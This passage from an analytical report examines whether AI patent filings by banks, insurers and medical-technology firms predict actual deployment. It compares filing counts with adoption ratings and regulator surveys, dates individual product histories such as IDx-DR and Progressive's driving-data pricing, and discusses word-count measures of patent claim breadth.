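
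This is the best support in the banking research for patents coming before use. Adoption changes what patents are associated with, which couldn't happen if patenting and firm-wide use were the same event. The pattern fits a bank that spends money on inventing and patenting for a while before it rolls the systems out.

However, poor profits might lead to patents rather than the reverse, since a bank under pressure to cut branches might invest in AI to do so. The sample of 31 banks is also small, and a few banks hold most of the patents, so the results could depend heavily on Capital One, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. The study was designed to explain performance, so it doesn't give the number of years between patenting and adoption, which a forecaster would want.

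Individual cases can link a patent to a system in use more directly. Evident's *How banks can slow OpenAI* reports that TD Bank has patented features of its virtual assistant and is now expanding the assistant across the business. But this is the bank's own account, and banks are more likely to announce patents on successful products than on products they dropped.

### The three tests applied to banks

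The first test is whether filings come before deployment by more than the 18-month publication delay. None of the banking studies dates both the filing and the deployment of the same system. Yu and colleagues' ratings could in principle date deployment, but Wells Fargo, for example, appears to adopt AI, abandon it and adopt it again within two years.

Some evidence suggests that companies may use AI before their patent filings rise. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) used installation dates for AI products and found that companies that installed them went on to file more patents than companies that didn't. The later patents also had more claims and received more citations. The study covers companies in general rather than banks, and all patents rather than AI patents. It also doesn't rule out earlier AI patents by the same companies. But if banks behave similarly, a rise in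 a bank's filings may be partly a result of AI it already uses rather than an early sign of adoption.

The second test is whether banks with more filings use more AI. The 2025 ratings don't show that they do, even though the large filers include the biggest US banks, whose size should have given them an advantage. Regional banks such as Citizens and Regions got the same rating as JPMorgan Chase. The scale may be too coarse to show a difference, so the test is closer to inconclusive than to a clear failure.

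The third test is whether filings improve a forecast that already uses past deployment. The ratings allow a rough version of this test. A forecast made at the end of 2024 that each of the 19 institutions would keep its 2024 rating in 2025 would have been right for 12, off by one point for six and off by two points for BNY, which rose from 3 to 5.

Patents would have improved on this only if they had identified the institutions whose ratings were about to change. Ratings rose for Capital One, Morgan Stanley, BNY and State Street, two of which are among the ten largest filers. Ratings fell for three institutions, including JPMorgan Chase. Raising the forecast by one point for every large filer would have been right for two banks and wrong for the other seven.

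A forecaster at the end of 2024 would also have had less information than the table suggests. Few applications with priority dates after June 2023 were public by then. Evident's ranking counts filings since January 2023, so a forecaster could have used only about the first six months of them to predict 2025.

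## Insurers: filing counts compared with regulators' surveys

There was no good measure of AI use to compare with banks' patents, but the measure for insurers is better because regulators in the United States and Europe have asked them directly about AI. The surveys seem at first to conflict with the patent record. By Evident's count, insurers' AI patent filings are 30% below their 2020 peak, while regulators keep finding more AI in use.

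The patent counts and the surveys can both be accurate, because a yearly count measures new inventions and a survey measures how many firms use AI at all. An insurer that filed 50 applications in 2020 and none since may still run all the software described in them. But a forecaster who took the falling count as a sign of declining interest in AI would have been wrong, so it matters why filings fell.

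### Three companies with most of the patents

Evident tracks 30 large insurers in North America and Europe. Its counts since 2014, reported in the trade publication Carrier Management, show 326 AI patents for State Farm, 218 for USAA and 136 for Allstate, which together make up 77% of the total. Property and casualty insurers, which cover cars, homes and liability, hold 89%. The three companies' counts and combined share imply a total of about 880 patents, from which the other figures in the table are calculated.

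| Holder | AI patents since 2014 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State Farm | 326 | 37% |
| USAA | 218 | 25% |
| Allstate | 136 | 15% |
| Other property and casualty insurers | about 105 | 12% |
| Life and all other insurers | about 100 | 11% |

The patents outside the top three companies split almost evenly between property and casualty insurers and everyone else, so the 89% mostly reflects those three. USAA also owns a bank, so some of its patents may have little to do with insurance.

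### Two figures that do not fit

Published accounts disagree about when generative AI reached 31% of insurers' AI filings, up from 4%. Carrier Management describes a rise between 2014 and October 2025. Evident gives 2023, as do InsuranceNewsNet's *Most insurance AI patents come from just 3 U.S. insurers, study finds* (2025) and Recamara's *State Farm, USAA and Allstate leading the way for AI patents*. The 2023 date is almost certainly right. That was the last year whose applications were all due to be public by October 2025, so Evident probably collected the data that month. Evident gives no year for the 4% and attributes the rise to just six insurers.

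Evident's claim that Capital One holds "2.5x more" AI patents than the top three insurers combined is also hard to reconcile with bank filing counts. The insurers' total since 2014 is 680, so Capital One would need about 1,700. But 21 large banks together have filed only 1,516 since January 2023, and bank filings have grown so fast that most should date from after 2022.

The claim probably covers only filings since January 2023. Evident says its insurance database holds more than 150 patents, which matches the 166 that the 30 insurers have filed since then. If the top three filed 77% of those, Capital One would have between 320 and 450, depending on whether "2.5x more" means 2.5 or 3.5 times as many. The higher figure fits better, because Capital One is the largest of the three banks that hold three quarters of bank AI patents. The ratio is not a sound basis for comparing the two industries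 over the whole decade.

### What regulators found

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators, has organised four surveys of insurers. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the number of insurers that answered each one and the share that use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it.

| Line of insurance | When insurers answered | Insurers | Use, plan or explore AI | Older statistical models counted as AI? |
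| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto | Due October 2021 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | Due December 2022 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | November 2024 to January 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

Answers to the auto survey were due in October 2021, according to NAIC's *Data Call*, but the report did not appear until December 2022. The samples also lean towards larger firms. The auto survey went to insurers with at least $75 million in auto premiums, and the life survey to those with at least $250 million in life premiums, as Hilton (2023) reports in *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*.

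The last column matters because insurers have set prices for decades with generalised linear models, a standard statistical method. The auto and home surveys left these models out, while the life and health surveys counted them (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). Life insurers reported the least AI even though their survey used the widest definition.

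The headline shares also include firms that were only thinking about AI. A figure for current use is available for health insurers. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, reports that 78 of 93, or 84%, use AI. Use in any one area is lower. Humphreys reports that 70% have AI for fraud detection in production, but that percentage excludes insurers with no plans for AI in that area. Of all 93 insurers, 42, or 45%, have it in production. For prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment in advance, the figure is 18, or 19%.

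The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) surveyed 209 insurers in 22 countries about their position in 2022. EIOPA's *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) found that 50% of respondents in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance used AI. A 2019 EIOPA review found that 31% of the motor and health insurers it surveyed used AI, but the samples differ, so the rise from 31% to 50% is only a rough guide. The result also depends on the question asked, since replies to a different one suggested that 61% of the 209 insurers used AI.

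In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 95% of insurance firms used AI, the highest share of any part of UK finance. Only 19 insurers responded, so the 95% represents 18 firms.

### Does truncation explain the fall?

In December 2025, an analyst could see few applications with priority dates after mid-2024. If Evident compared 2020 with 2024 or 2025, the missing applications could account for much of the 30% fall. Evident doesn't name the later year, but its other figures give a good indication of which it was.

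Evident's figures fit 2023 better than 2024 as the comparison year for the 30% fall. Evident reports that filings have grown by 21% a year since 2014. Assuming they rose steadily to 2020 and fell steadily afterwards, a comparison year of 2024 would imply 190 to 225 filings in 2023 and 2024 combined, given the growth rate, the 30% fall and the total of 880. Evident counted only 166 since January 2023. On the same assumption, a comparison year of 2023 implies about 130 to 150 filings in 2020 and 90 to 105 in 2023. That leaves 60 to 80 for 2024 and 2025, about what truncated data would show.

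The comparison year is therefore probably 2023, and applications from that year were due to be public by mid-2025. If so, truncation doesn't explain the fall from 2020 to 2023, but it does mean that nobody can yet tell whether filings have recovered since. InsuranceNewsNet's description of activity as "currently" 30% below the peak is misleading, because the newest complete year was almost two years old.

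This could be wrong in two ways. Evident uses "patents" and "filings" interchangeably, and if it counts only granted patents, many applications from 2023 would still be missing. A rise in nonpublication requests after 2020 would also look like a fall in filings.

On this estimate, a 30% fall is only about 40 applications a year. State Farm alone has averaged about 30 a year since 2014, so one company's decision to file less could produce most of the decline. Evident's members could quickly check whether that happened. The 31% share for generative AI is also only about 30 applications.

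### Do insurers buy AI instead?

Insurers, like banks, buy a lot of AI from vendors that hold the patents, and the amount varies by line of business and task.

- Auto and home insurers mostly build their own pricing and underwriting models, according to the NAIC, though vendors supply about half of the models used for marketing.
- Life insurers get more than half of their marketing, pricing and underwriting models from third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Fall 2023 National Meeting Highlights* (2023).
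- Among the 78 health insurers using AI, DeFrain and colleagues found 43 that develop it internally with third-party components, 12 that rely entirely on vendors and 8 that do it all themselves.
- European insurers built 66% of their AI uses in-house in 2022, but bought most of their chatbots.

Buying AI from vendors may help explain why life insurers hold few patents. It could explain a fall in filings between 2020 and 2023 only if insurers bought a larger share of their AI at the end of that period than at the start, and these surveys can't show such a change because each covers a single date. The Bank of England found that vendors' share grew, but its comparison covers all of UK finance and starts in 2022, two years after filings peaked.

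Generative AI has probably pushed insurers further towards vendors. EIOPA (2026) found that European insurers rely heavily on third parties for generative AI. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that they tend to buy standard products for general tasks and build their own applications, on top of another company's model, where they want a competitive edge. Large insurers are still hiring, though, and Sclafane (2026), in *Ranking*, reports that one in 50 employees at 30 large insurers is an AI specialist.

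A better test would count the vendors' patents. Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation* names three companies that sell to insurers: Shift for fraud detection, Tractable for claims assessment and Simplifai for automating office work. If filings by such firms rose after 2020 while insurers' filings fell, the vendor explanation would look much stronger.

### Do the rules favour sensors?

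Evident attributes the lead of property and casualty insurers to patent law. Their inventions often use sensors, such as devices that record how a customer drives, and patent offices accept such inventions more readily than new ways to price a policy.

Insurers' reported uses of AI give this some support. In the auto survey, 70% of insurers reported using AI in claims and 2% in loss prevention, according to Mayer Brown (2022). Among home insurers, the figures were 54% and 14%, according to Hilton (2023) in *NAIC: 70% of homeowner insurers are using AI, or are interested*. Monitoring risks with sensors is largely a form of loss prevention, so if many of the patents cover it, they cluster where patent law is favorable rather than where use is common. This comparison is rough, because insurers also use driving data to set prices, and Evident counts more patents on claims and underwriting than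 on anything else.

Patent law is a weak explanation for the fall. The leading US ruling on software patents dates from 2014, so it applied both while filings rose and while they fell. It also applies to every property and casualty insurer, yet three of them hold most of the patents. Legal rules may influence which inventions insurers patent, but the decline must have another cause. The published data can't show whether that cause was a move to vendors or a change of policy at one or two companies.

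### Life and health insurers

If patents can distinguish between lines of insurance, the lines with few patents should use less AI.

Patent counts and regulators' surveys both indicate less AI use in life insurance than in property and casualty insurance. In the United States, life insurers reported less AI use than auto and home insurers, even under a broader definition. The European comparison is more direct because a single survey covered both groups, and it found that AI use in life insurance was about half that in non-life insurance. Patent counts greatly exaggerate the gap, however, since property and casualty insurers hold about eight times as many AI patents as all other insurers combined.

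Filing counts are a poor indicator of AI use in health insurance. Life insurers, health insurers and reinsurers together account for about 100 patents at most, but 84% of US health insurers already use AI. The survey's wider definition of AI probably explains little of that figure. Most of the health insurers told regulators that generalised linear models applied to less than a quarter of their business, and the most common named technique was one that combines several machine-learning models. The survey shows that health insurers use a great deal of AI, but it can't show that they use more than auto insurers because it is three years newer than the auto survey.

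The failure may be partly due to a gap in the patent count. None of the seven companies whose patents Evident cites as examples is a specialist health insurer. If the 30 insurers include few or none, the count has no bearing on health insurance. A forecaster should search for health insurers' patents separately before concluding that they file little.

Data on individual insurers would be far better than data on three or four lines of business, but state law keeps each insurer's answers to the NAIC surveys confidential. The annual-report ratings used for the banks don't help either, because State Farm and USAA are not listed companies. In March 2026, regulators in 12 states were piloting a new tool for examining how individual insurers use AI, but they will probably keep those results private too.

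### Too late for auto, and for generative AI

Even a correct reading of the 2020 peak in patent filings would have come too late to predict auto insurers' interest in AI. The last applications from 2020 became public in mid-2022, but 88% of auto insurers were already using AI or considering it by October 2021. The public didn't learn this until the end of 2022.

Generative AI followed a similar pattern. The 31% share for 2023 pointed in the right direction, but an analyst could not have calculated the full figure until mid-2025. In February 2026 EIOPA reported that 65% of 347 European insurers were already using generative AI, although most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The filings may still have given some warning of routine use, as distinct from trials.

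The patents were less useful for predicting how insurers would use generative AI. Insurers' generative AI patents mainly concern customer service and claims. In the EIOPA survey, 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices, drafting emails and helping programmers, and 36% faced customers. Some of the difference may come from geography, since the patents are mostly American and the survey is European. But in either place, an insurer that drafts emails with a purchased language model has nothing to patent.

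## Dated histories of individual products

Industry totals can't show how long any one invention took to reach customers. That takes a known product, the patent behind it and a date for each step between them. Six products, two from each sector, are worth trying this on:

- IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease
- DAX, which writes doctors' notes
- Erica, Bank of America's assistant
- Upstart's credit model
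- Progressive's pricing from driving data
- Allstate's in-vehicle assistant

The main difficulty is matching patents to products, but US law gives some companies a reason to publish this information. A patent owner who sells a patented product can usually claim damages for the period before it warned an infringer only if the product carries the patent number or the address of a web page that lists it. Medical device makers therefore sometimes publish such lists, while banks and insurers that sell services have much less reason to.

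### IDx-DR: one product, two very different lags

IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, without a doctor reading the image. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the software as LumineticsCore. Digital Diagnostics' *Patents* (2025) lists six US patents for the product and notes that there may be others.

The oldest of the six came from the University of Iowa. *Automatic Detection of Red Lesions in Digital Color Fundus Photographs* (Abramoff, van Ginneken and Niemeijer, 2009) covers a method in which software cleans up the photograph, picks out spots that might be lesions, and uses a classifier and hand-designed features to estimate the probability that each spot is a lesion. The priority date is 31 March 2005. The application became public on 16 November 2006, and the patent office granted the patent in January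 2009.

Automated eye screening was not new even in 2005. Abramoff and colleagues mention a commercial system for finding red lesions whose makers had released accuracy figures but not their method. A forecaster who treated the Iowa filing as the start of automated eye screening would have missed this earlier system.

The inventor Michael Abramoff founded IDx in 2010, and the company licensed the university's patents. In May 2013, IDx announced that it could sell IDx-DR in 31 European countries (*Fully Automated Diagnostic Device Receives CE Certification*, 2013). The announcement came 97 months after the priority date and 78 months after publication.

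The software then changed. IDx described the 2013 version as applying a series of image filters and tallying their measurements into a disease index. In April 2015 the company filed a provisional application on training neural networks to find features in retinal images. *Systems and methods for feature detection in retinal images* (Niemeijer, Amelon and colleagues, 2018) describes training several networks, choosing the best, adding its mistakes to the training data and repeating the process. Its application became public in October 2016.

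The FDA received the company's request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. The first US patients had the test on 12 June at a diabetes clinic in Iowa, according to University of Iowa Health Care's *UI-developed technology diagnoses leading cause of blindness*.

Measured to that first clinic, the 2005 filing has a deployment lag of 158 months and a usable lead of 139, while the 2015 filing has a lag of 38 months and a usable lead of 20. Both measurements are valid, but they suit different questions. The 2005 filing could have told someone something about whether software would ever screen eyes, but anyone who wanted to know when neural networks would do it needed the 2015 filing. Measured to the European launch, the 2015 filing has a negative lag, because it came 23 months after IDx was free to sell the product there.

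The maker's patent list omits the patent that Niemeijer and colleagues obtained in 2018 but includes a later one on the same research, *Autonomous diagnosis of a disorder in a patient from image analysis* (Niemeijer, Amelon and colleagues, 2023). The later patent is a divisional, which means its application was split off from an earlier one and keeps the same description. It was filed on 30 October 2018 and became public in May 2019, so an analyst who looked up only the listed patent would wrongly conclude that the company first filed four months after launch. The description had been public since 2016. Any study that matches patents to products by machine should use the earliest date in the patent family, or it will find many filings that seem to follow launch when they don't.

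The FDA's review took only 89 days, or 85 according to Digital Diagnostics' *AI alone now making the diagnosis*, which puts the whole effort at eight years. Regulation still accounts for much of the delay, since the company had to run a trial first. Abramoff said the biggest challenge was that nobody had ever approved a system that makes a diagnosis without a human present. IDx already had a clinical trial under way in May 2013, but the trial on which the FDA based its decision finished only in 2017, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

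Use has grown slowly since the FDA's decision. The American Diabetes Association first supported this kind of exam in its 2020 standards of care, and a billing code became available in January 2021, 33 months after the decision. Medicare's national rate that year was $45.36, the median rate private insurers had negotiated was $127.81, and the cameras can cost up to $20,000, according to KFF Health News.

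Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports on the records of about five million patients with diabetes at 62 US health-care organisations. Only 0.09% of them had an AI eye exam from 2021 to 2023. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while remote imaging read by people almost tripled. The AI figures also include a competing product, EyeArt, so IDx-DR's share must be smaller.

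The manufacturer has reported deployment in over 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. This figure and the one for the 62 organisations could both be right if most clinics use the software on few patients, or if most of them are outside those organisations. In either case, it would be hard to judge whether a forecast of "wide use by 2023" had come true. The 2005 patent was due to expire in October 2026, so well over half its term had passed before there was a US product.

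### DAX: the press release came out with the patent application

Nuance, now part of Microsoft, sells Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX), software that listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. According to FuckEHR's *Cleared, approved, or neither*, an anonymous web page built from FDA data, DAX had no 510(k) clearance in May 2026, so this history uses its launch date in place of an authorisation date. Nuance (2020) announced general availability on 24 February 2020.

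Several Nuance patents titled "Automated clinical documentation system and method" are plausible candidates for DAX. One of them (Owen, Almendro Barreda and Sharma, 2019) became public on 14 February 2019 and concerns a device that monitors the people in a consultation, partly with cameras. The owner, subject and timing fit DAX, but there is no firmer evidence of a connection, so the table below leaves the patent cells for DAX empty.

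*Automated clinical documentation system and method* (Owen, 2021) was filed on 8 August 2018. Its application number is within a hundred of the one published in February 2019, so Nuance probably filed the two together. Publication only six months after filing implies an earlier provisional application, and counting back 18 months from publication gives a priority date of about August 2017. If the match is right, the lag to launch would be about 30 months and the usable lead 12 months.

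The patent application became public 12 months before the product's official launch, but it would have been of little use to a forecaster because Nuance first unveiled the product that same month, February 2019 (Weiss, 2020). Anyone reading the health-technology press knew as much as anyone reading patents, and in plainer language. The lead to first use was also shorter than 12 months, since Healthcare IT News' *Nuance launches new Ambient Clinical Intelligence technology* names Novant Health, Rush University Medical Center and SSM Health as existing users at launch.

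Patent grants would have been no help as early indicators of the launch. *Automated clinical documentation system and method* (Owen, Almendro Barreda and Sharma, 2020) was granted on 28 January 2020, four weeks before the launch, and Owen's patent followed in September 2021, 18 months after it.

The first good evidence of routine use is from January 2021, when Rush extended DAX to 14 specialties after a pilot, according to Nuance (2021). This evidence covers only one medical centre and comes from the vendor. Based on the inferred dates, the expansion came 41 months after the patent filing and 23 months after its publication.

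The technology behind the product's name has since changed. AuntMinnie's *Nuance releases new AI healthcare documentation app* describes DAX Express, a later version that uses OpenAI's GPT-4. The 2018 applications may still cover how the software captures a conversation, but they can't have described GPT-4, which did not exist yet. Models like GPT-4 probably contributed more to the spread of note-writing software to most US hospitals by 2025 than anything in Nuance's early filings did.

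### Erica and Upstart: launches without a matching patent

Bank of America announced Erica, the assistant in its mobile app, in October 2016 and released it to customers in the first half of 2018. By the end of 2019 the bank was reporting about 10 million users.

Bank of America is one of the three banks that dominate AI patenting in banking, so many of its patents could relate to Erica, its virtual assistant. A patent on understanding customers' questions might cover Erica, a call-centre system or something the bank never built. Without a statement from the bank linking a particular patent to Erica, choosing the one with the most convenient date would be guesswork.

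If the bank had filed its first application on the day it announced Erica, the application would have become public in April 2018, in the middle of the rollout, and given almost no usable lead. For an application to become public before the announcement, it would have needed a priority date before April 2015.

Upstart's main asset is a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, using education and employment history as well as the usual credit data. Upstart began lending in 2014 and later supplied the model to banks. By the time it went public in December 2020, borrowers had taken out hundreds of thousands of loans through Upstart.

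No patent can be tied to Upstart's credit model with any confidence. A lender has good reason to keep such a model secret, as banks do with their fraud models. A 2017 letter from the US consumer finance regulator responded to the company's own description of its lending model. A forecaster interested in AI lending would have learned more from that letter than from a patent search.

### Progressive: a 1996 idea and twenty years of filings

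Progressive, a large US car insurer, filed its first application on pricing insurance from driving data on 29 January 1996. This is the clearest match between a patent and a product in insurance and finance, because the company announced the link. Insurance Journal's *Progressive Awarded Second Patent for Usage-Based* (2000) connects the company's second patent to Autograph, a system that billed customers monthly and based premiums partly on how much, when and where they drove. Autograph is the ancestor of the driving-data programmes that insurers now run with machine learning, but it is not AI in today's sense, and an AI filter might well miss its patents.

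Before late 2000 the US patent office kept applications secret until grant, so nothing appeared in US records until Progressive received its first patent in 1998. The company also filed internationally on 17 January 1997. Such applications are normally published 18 months after the priority date, which would be about July 1997. The European version appeared in November 1998, according to the European Patent Office's *Motor Vehicle Monitoring System for Determining a Cost of Insurance* (1998).

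Customers were using Autograph by July 2000, so the deployment lag was at most 54 months, and the usable lead was at most 36 months from the international publication or 20 months from the European one. But Autograph was a trial in Texas. Progressive's national programme, Snapshot, arrived around 2011, about 15 years after the first filing. A forecaster who read the 1997 publication and predicted that insurers would soon price by driving behaviour would have identified the trend correctly but expected it to become widespread more than a decade too early.

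Progressive kept adding to the patent family long after 1996. Google Patents' *Motor vehicle monitoring system for determining a cost of insurance* lists one filing from June 2008 and four more between December 2011 and September 2012, all claiming the 1996 date. It also shows that the last of these was granted in September 2017.

Progressive's five patents complicate counts by priority year, the method careful analysts usually use. A count made in 2005 would have missed all five. A count made today would put them in 1996, when Progressive was starting out in driving-data insurance, though the company filed them later, as that insurance was becoming a real market. Truncation normally distorts the last few years of a series, but the count for 1996 was still rising more than 15 years later.

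The later filings also overlapped with a legal fight over Progressive's driving-data patents, which began when Progressive sued Liberty Mutual, a rival insurer, in 2010. Liberty Mutual asked the US patent office's trial board to cancel the claims, and in 2014 the board found most of those it reviewed unpatentable. A federal appeals court largely upheld this in 2015. The record of the second patent, *Motor vehicle monitoring system for determining a cost of insurance* (McMillan, Craig and Heinen, 2000), includes certificates from both a re-examination and a board trial. According to RPX (2000), the patent has since expired.

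Progressive's patent was still an early sign of driving-data insurance, even though the company lost the claims. The board was deciding whether Progressive deserved a monopoly, and this kind of insurance kept spreading regardless of the ruling. The lawsuit may have been a better signal for forecasting. A company rarely sues over a product nobody else sells, so the 2010 suit was public evidence that at least one large competitor was already in the market. It came too late to predict the first launch, but before most drivers had heard of the idea.

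### Allstate: a patent without a product

Of the six products, only Allstate's assistant has a history that starts from a patent. Carrier Management reports that Evident's list of notable insurer patents includes an in-vehicle AI assistant that would automate claims and offer discounts based on behaviour. The list gives no patent number or launch date.

At least three Allstate patents could be related:

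- SADO's *Allstate Insurance Secures Patent for Car Interior Data Collection* (2015) covers sensors inside the car that might measure alcohol on the driver's breath or pick up a loud stereo. A spokeswoman talked about giving drivers broader information on traffic and outside conditions.
- InsuranceNewsNet's *Patent Issued for Driving cues and coaching* (2023) reports on a patent with teenage drivers in mind, which Allstate filed in May 2020 and received in March 2023.
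- InsuranceNewsNet's *Patent Issued for Processing system having a machine learning engine* (2024) covers a digital assistant that makes "altruistic recommendations" to its user.

None of the three obviously matches Evident's description, which combines claims and discounts. Allstate's row of the table is empty because it has no confirmed patent and no known launch.

Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allstate* describes a generative AI system that the company has introduced to draft many of its messages to customers. Allstate may have patents on that too, but a forecaster who relied on its in-vehicle patents would have expected AI in the car rather than in the claims department's correspondence, where the company is known to use it.

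### The dates together

The lags below run from the priority date to the first known use by customers or patients, and the usable leads run from publication to that first use. An empty cell means no date can be tied to the product with confidence.

| Product | Priority | Public | Granted | Authorisation or launch | First evidence of wide use | Deployment lag | Usable lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
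| IDx-DR, first filing | Mar 2005 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2009 | FDA Apr 2018, first clinic June 2018 | None by end of 2023 | 158 months | 139 months |
| IDx-DR, neural network filing | Apr 2015 | Oct 2016 | Oct 2018 | As above | None by end of 2023 | 38 months | 20 months |
| Nuance DAX | | | | Feb 2020 | 2025, for note-writing software in general | | |
| Erica | | | | First half of 2018 | End of 2019 | | |
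| Upstart's credit model | | | | 2014 | 2020 | | |
| Progressive's driving-data pricing | Jan 1996 | About July 1997 | May 2000 (second patent) | Trial by July 2000 | About 2011 | At most 54 months | At most 36 months |
| Allstate's in-vehicle assistant | | | | | | | |

Lag figures are available for only two of the six products. With the tentative figures for DAX included, lags range from 30 months to more than 13 years and usable leads from 12 months to more than 11 years. The lags measured from the two IDx-DR filings differ by 120 months, which suggests that the choice of patent can matter as much as the choice of product.

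The slowest step differed by product. IDx-DR took eight years to go from the first filing to a product that IDx could sell in Europe. The wait for wide use may prove longer, since it had already lasted more than five years at the end of 2023. Progressive took a decade to go from a trial to a national programme, more than twice as long as everything before it. Erica went from launch to wide use in less than two years, probably because the bank could put it straight into an app that millions of customers already had. A patent application contains almost nothing about the step from launch to wide use, which depends on payment rates, customers' habits and whether the company already has a way to reach them.

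Companies' own announcements were fairly good early indicators compared with patent filings. In a 2013 press release, 59 months before the FDA's decision, IDx named its product, mentioned a US trial and said it was in talks with the FDA. No patent application contained any of that information. Bank of America announced Erica at least 17 months before customers got it, and Nuance announced DAX a year in advance. These cases don't prove that announcements forecast better, because companies also announce products that never appear. But a patent's value as an early indicator has to be judged against what was already in the news, which lowers it in at least the DAX case.

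These histories can't show how often patent filings lead to products in use, since five of the six products were included because they reached customers. The six also tend to be well known, which brings the press coverage needed to date them. The lag between filing and first use could be quite different for a small vendor's fraud tool, but there would probably be no public record of when a customer first used it.

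Allstate's assistant is the only case that starts from a patent and the only one with no known launch, which is probably not a coincidence. One case can't show how often this happens. Finding out would require following a whole set of applications forward, and most of the work would be deciding what counts as a match between an application and a product. The Nuance and Allstate patents suggest that a good share of the applications would remain unresolved.

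## Claim breadth and what it tells a forecaster

The histories of DAX and Allstate's assistant both stalled because the patents didn't show which product, if any, was behind them. The breadth of the claims might help, since a claim on almost any software that sorts scans and a claim on one tool with a fixed threshold seem to come from companies at different stages. If breadth tracked closeness to market, a forecaster could judge how close a product was from the first published version of an application.

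### Counting words

A rival infringes a claim only by doing everything in it, so each added condition gives rivals another way around it. Conditions take words, which is why longer claims tend to be narrower. Marco, Sarnoff and deGrazia (2016), in *Patent Claims and Patent Scope*, turned this into two measures for millions of US applications and patents:

- the number of words in the shortest independent claim (fewer words means broader)
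- the number of independent claims (more claims means broader)

An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim refers to another claim and adds conditions to it. "The method of claim 1, wherein the image is a CT scan" has only 12 words, but it is narrower than claim 1 because it includes all of claim 1's conditions and adds another. For this reason, USPTO's *Patent Claims Variable Codebook* warns that its word counts for dependent claims do not accurately measure scope. Word counts can also be misleading for independent claims, because adding "or an MRI scan" to a list makes a claim both longer and broader.

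*How to Measure and Draw Causal Inferences with Patent Scope* (Kuhn and Thompson, 2019) checked a word-count measure against the judgement of patent attorneys, and the two agreed. Its version counts the words in the first claim and compares patents within the same technical field. However, Written Description's *Kuhn & Thompson on Measuring Patent Scope* (2017) notes that the panel had only seven attorneys and that it would be good to confirm they didn't know the study's design.

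In the same check, three older measures (the number of patent classes, the number of later citations and the number of claims) had either no relationship with the attorneys' judgements or a negative one. This weakens the evidence from Marco and colleagues, who supported their measures partly by showing that they are associated with more citations and classification codes. Word count therefore has better support than the number of independent claims.

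A newer approach replaces the word count with a probability. *A novel approach to measuring the scope of patent claims* (2023) defines scope as the reciprocal of a claim's self-information, which measures how surprising the text is:

scope = 1 ÷ self-information, where self-information = −log(probability of the claim's text)

A language model such as GPT-2 estimates a claim's probability. Unusual details make a claim less probable and so lower its scope, even when it has no more words than a plainer claim. If the model gave every word the same probability, self-information would be proportional to length, so word count is the crudest version of this method. The paper tests the method on claims that get narrower step by step, so the right order is known, and on a set of pencil-eraser claims that are all 25 words long. A likely weakness is that a rare word for a broad idea would make a claim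 look narrow.

### Two claims for one triage tool

The stroke company from the opening example could have claimed its software in either of these ways.

A broad claim might read, "A computer-implemented method comprising: receiving a medical image; applying a trained machine-learning model to the image to obtain an urgency score; and placing the image in a review queue according to the score."

A narrow claim might read, "A computer-implemented method comprising: receiving, from a hospital's CT scanner, a contrast-enhanced scan of a patient's head; resampling the scan to slices one millimetre thick; applying a first neural network to mark the middle cerebral artery; applying a second neural network, trained on scans labelled by at least three neuroradiologists, to estimate a probability that the marked artery is blocked; and, when the probability exceeds 0.8, moving the scan to the top of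 a radiologist's reading queue and sending a compressed preview of the scan to a stroke specialist's mobile phone within five minutes."

The table gives scores for the broad application, assumed to have three independent claims, and the narrow application, assumed to have one. Hyphenated terms count as one word. The last column comes from Marco and colleagues' data on 4 million applications published from 2001 to 2014.

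| Measure | Broad | Narrow | Published applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in shortest independent claim | 33 | 94 | Median 86, middle half 54 to 130 |
| Independent claims | 3 | 1 | Median 3, middle half 2 to 3 |
| Scope if every word were equally probable (narrow = 1) | 2.8 | 1 | |

The broad claim is shorter than at least three quarters of those in published applications, and it would cover software that sorts chest X-rays or mammograms as well as brain scans. The narrow claim would be easy to avoid, since a rival could use one network instead of two. Its word count is slightly above the median, so by this measure its breadth is ordinary, because a word count gives "0.8" the same weight as "the". Word counts are useful for ranking thousands of patents, but a forecaster judging ten applications should read them.

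### How examination narrows claims

Applicants have good reason to ask for the broadest claim they might get, because they can narrow it later. Suppose the stroke company files the broad claim as claim 1 and puts the details of the narrow one in dependent claims. The examiner rejects claim 1 because an older system already sorts scans by urgency, but would allow a dependent claim that adds the step of marking the artery. The company then gets its patent by moving that step into claim 1, which makes the claim longer and narrower without any change to the software.

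Marco and colleagues measured this narrowing in 2.1 million applications that became patents. The average length of the shortest independent claim rose from 111 words at publication to 156 at grant, and the average number of independent claims fell from 3.1 to 2.7. In about a quarter of the patents, the length of the shortest independent claim did not change. Applications that started broader or spent longer in examination generally narrowed more.

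The amount of narrowing varies a lot between the groups of examiners that handle different subjects.

| Examining group | Words at publication | Words at grant | Words added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer networks | 108 | 184 | 76 |
| Computer architecture and software | 108 | 176 | 68 |
| Transport, construction and electronic commerce | 125 | 179 | 54 |
| Mechanical engineering and medical devices | 117 | 168 | 51 |
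| Biotechnology and organic chemistry | 110 | 121 | 11 |

Biotechnology patents instead lose independent claims, about 1.5 each on average. Comparing AI patents in drug discovery with AI patents in banking by their length at grant would mostly measure these differences in practice.

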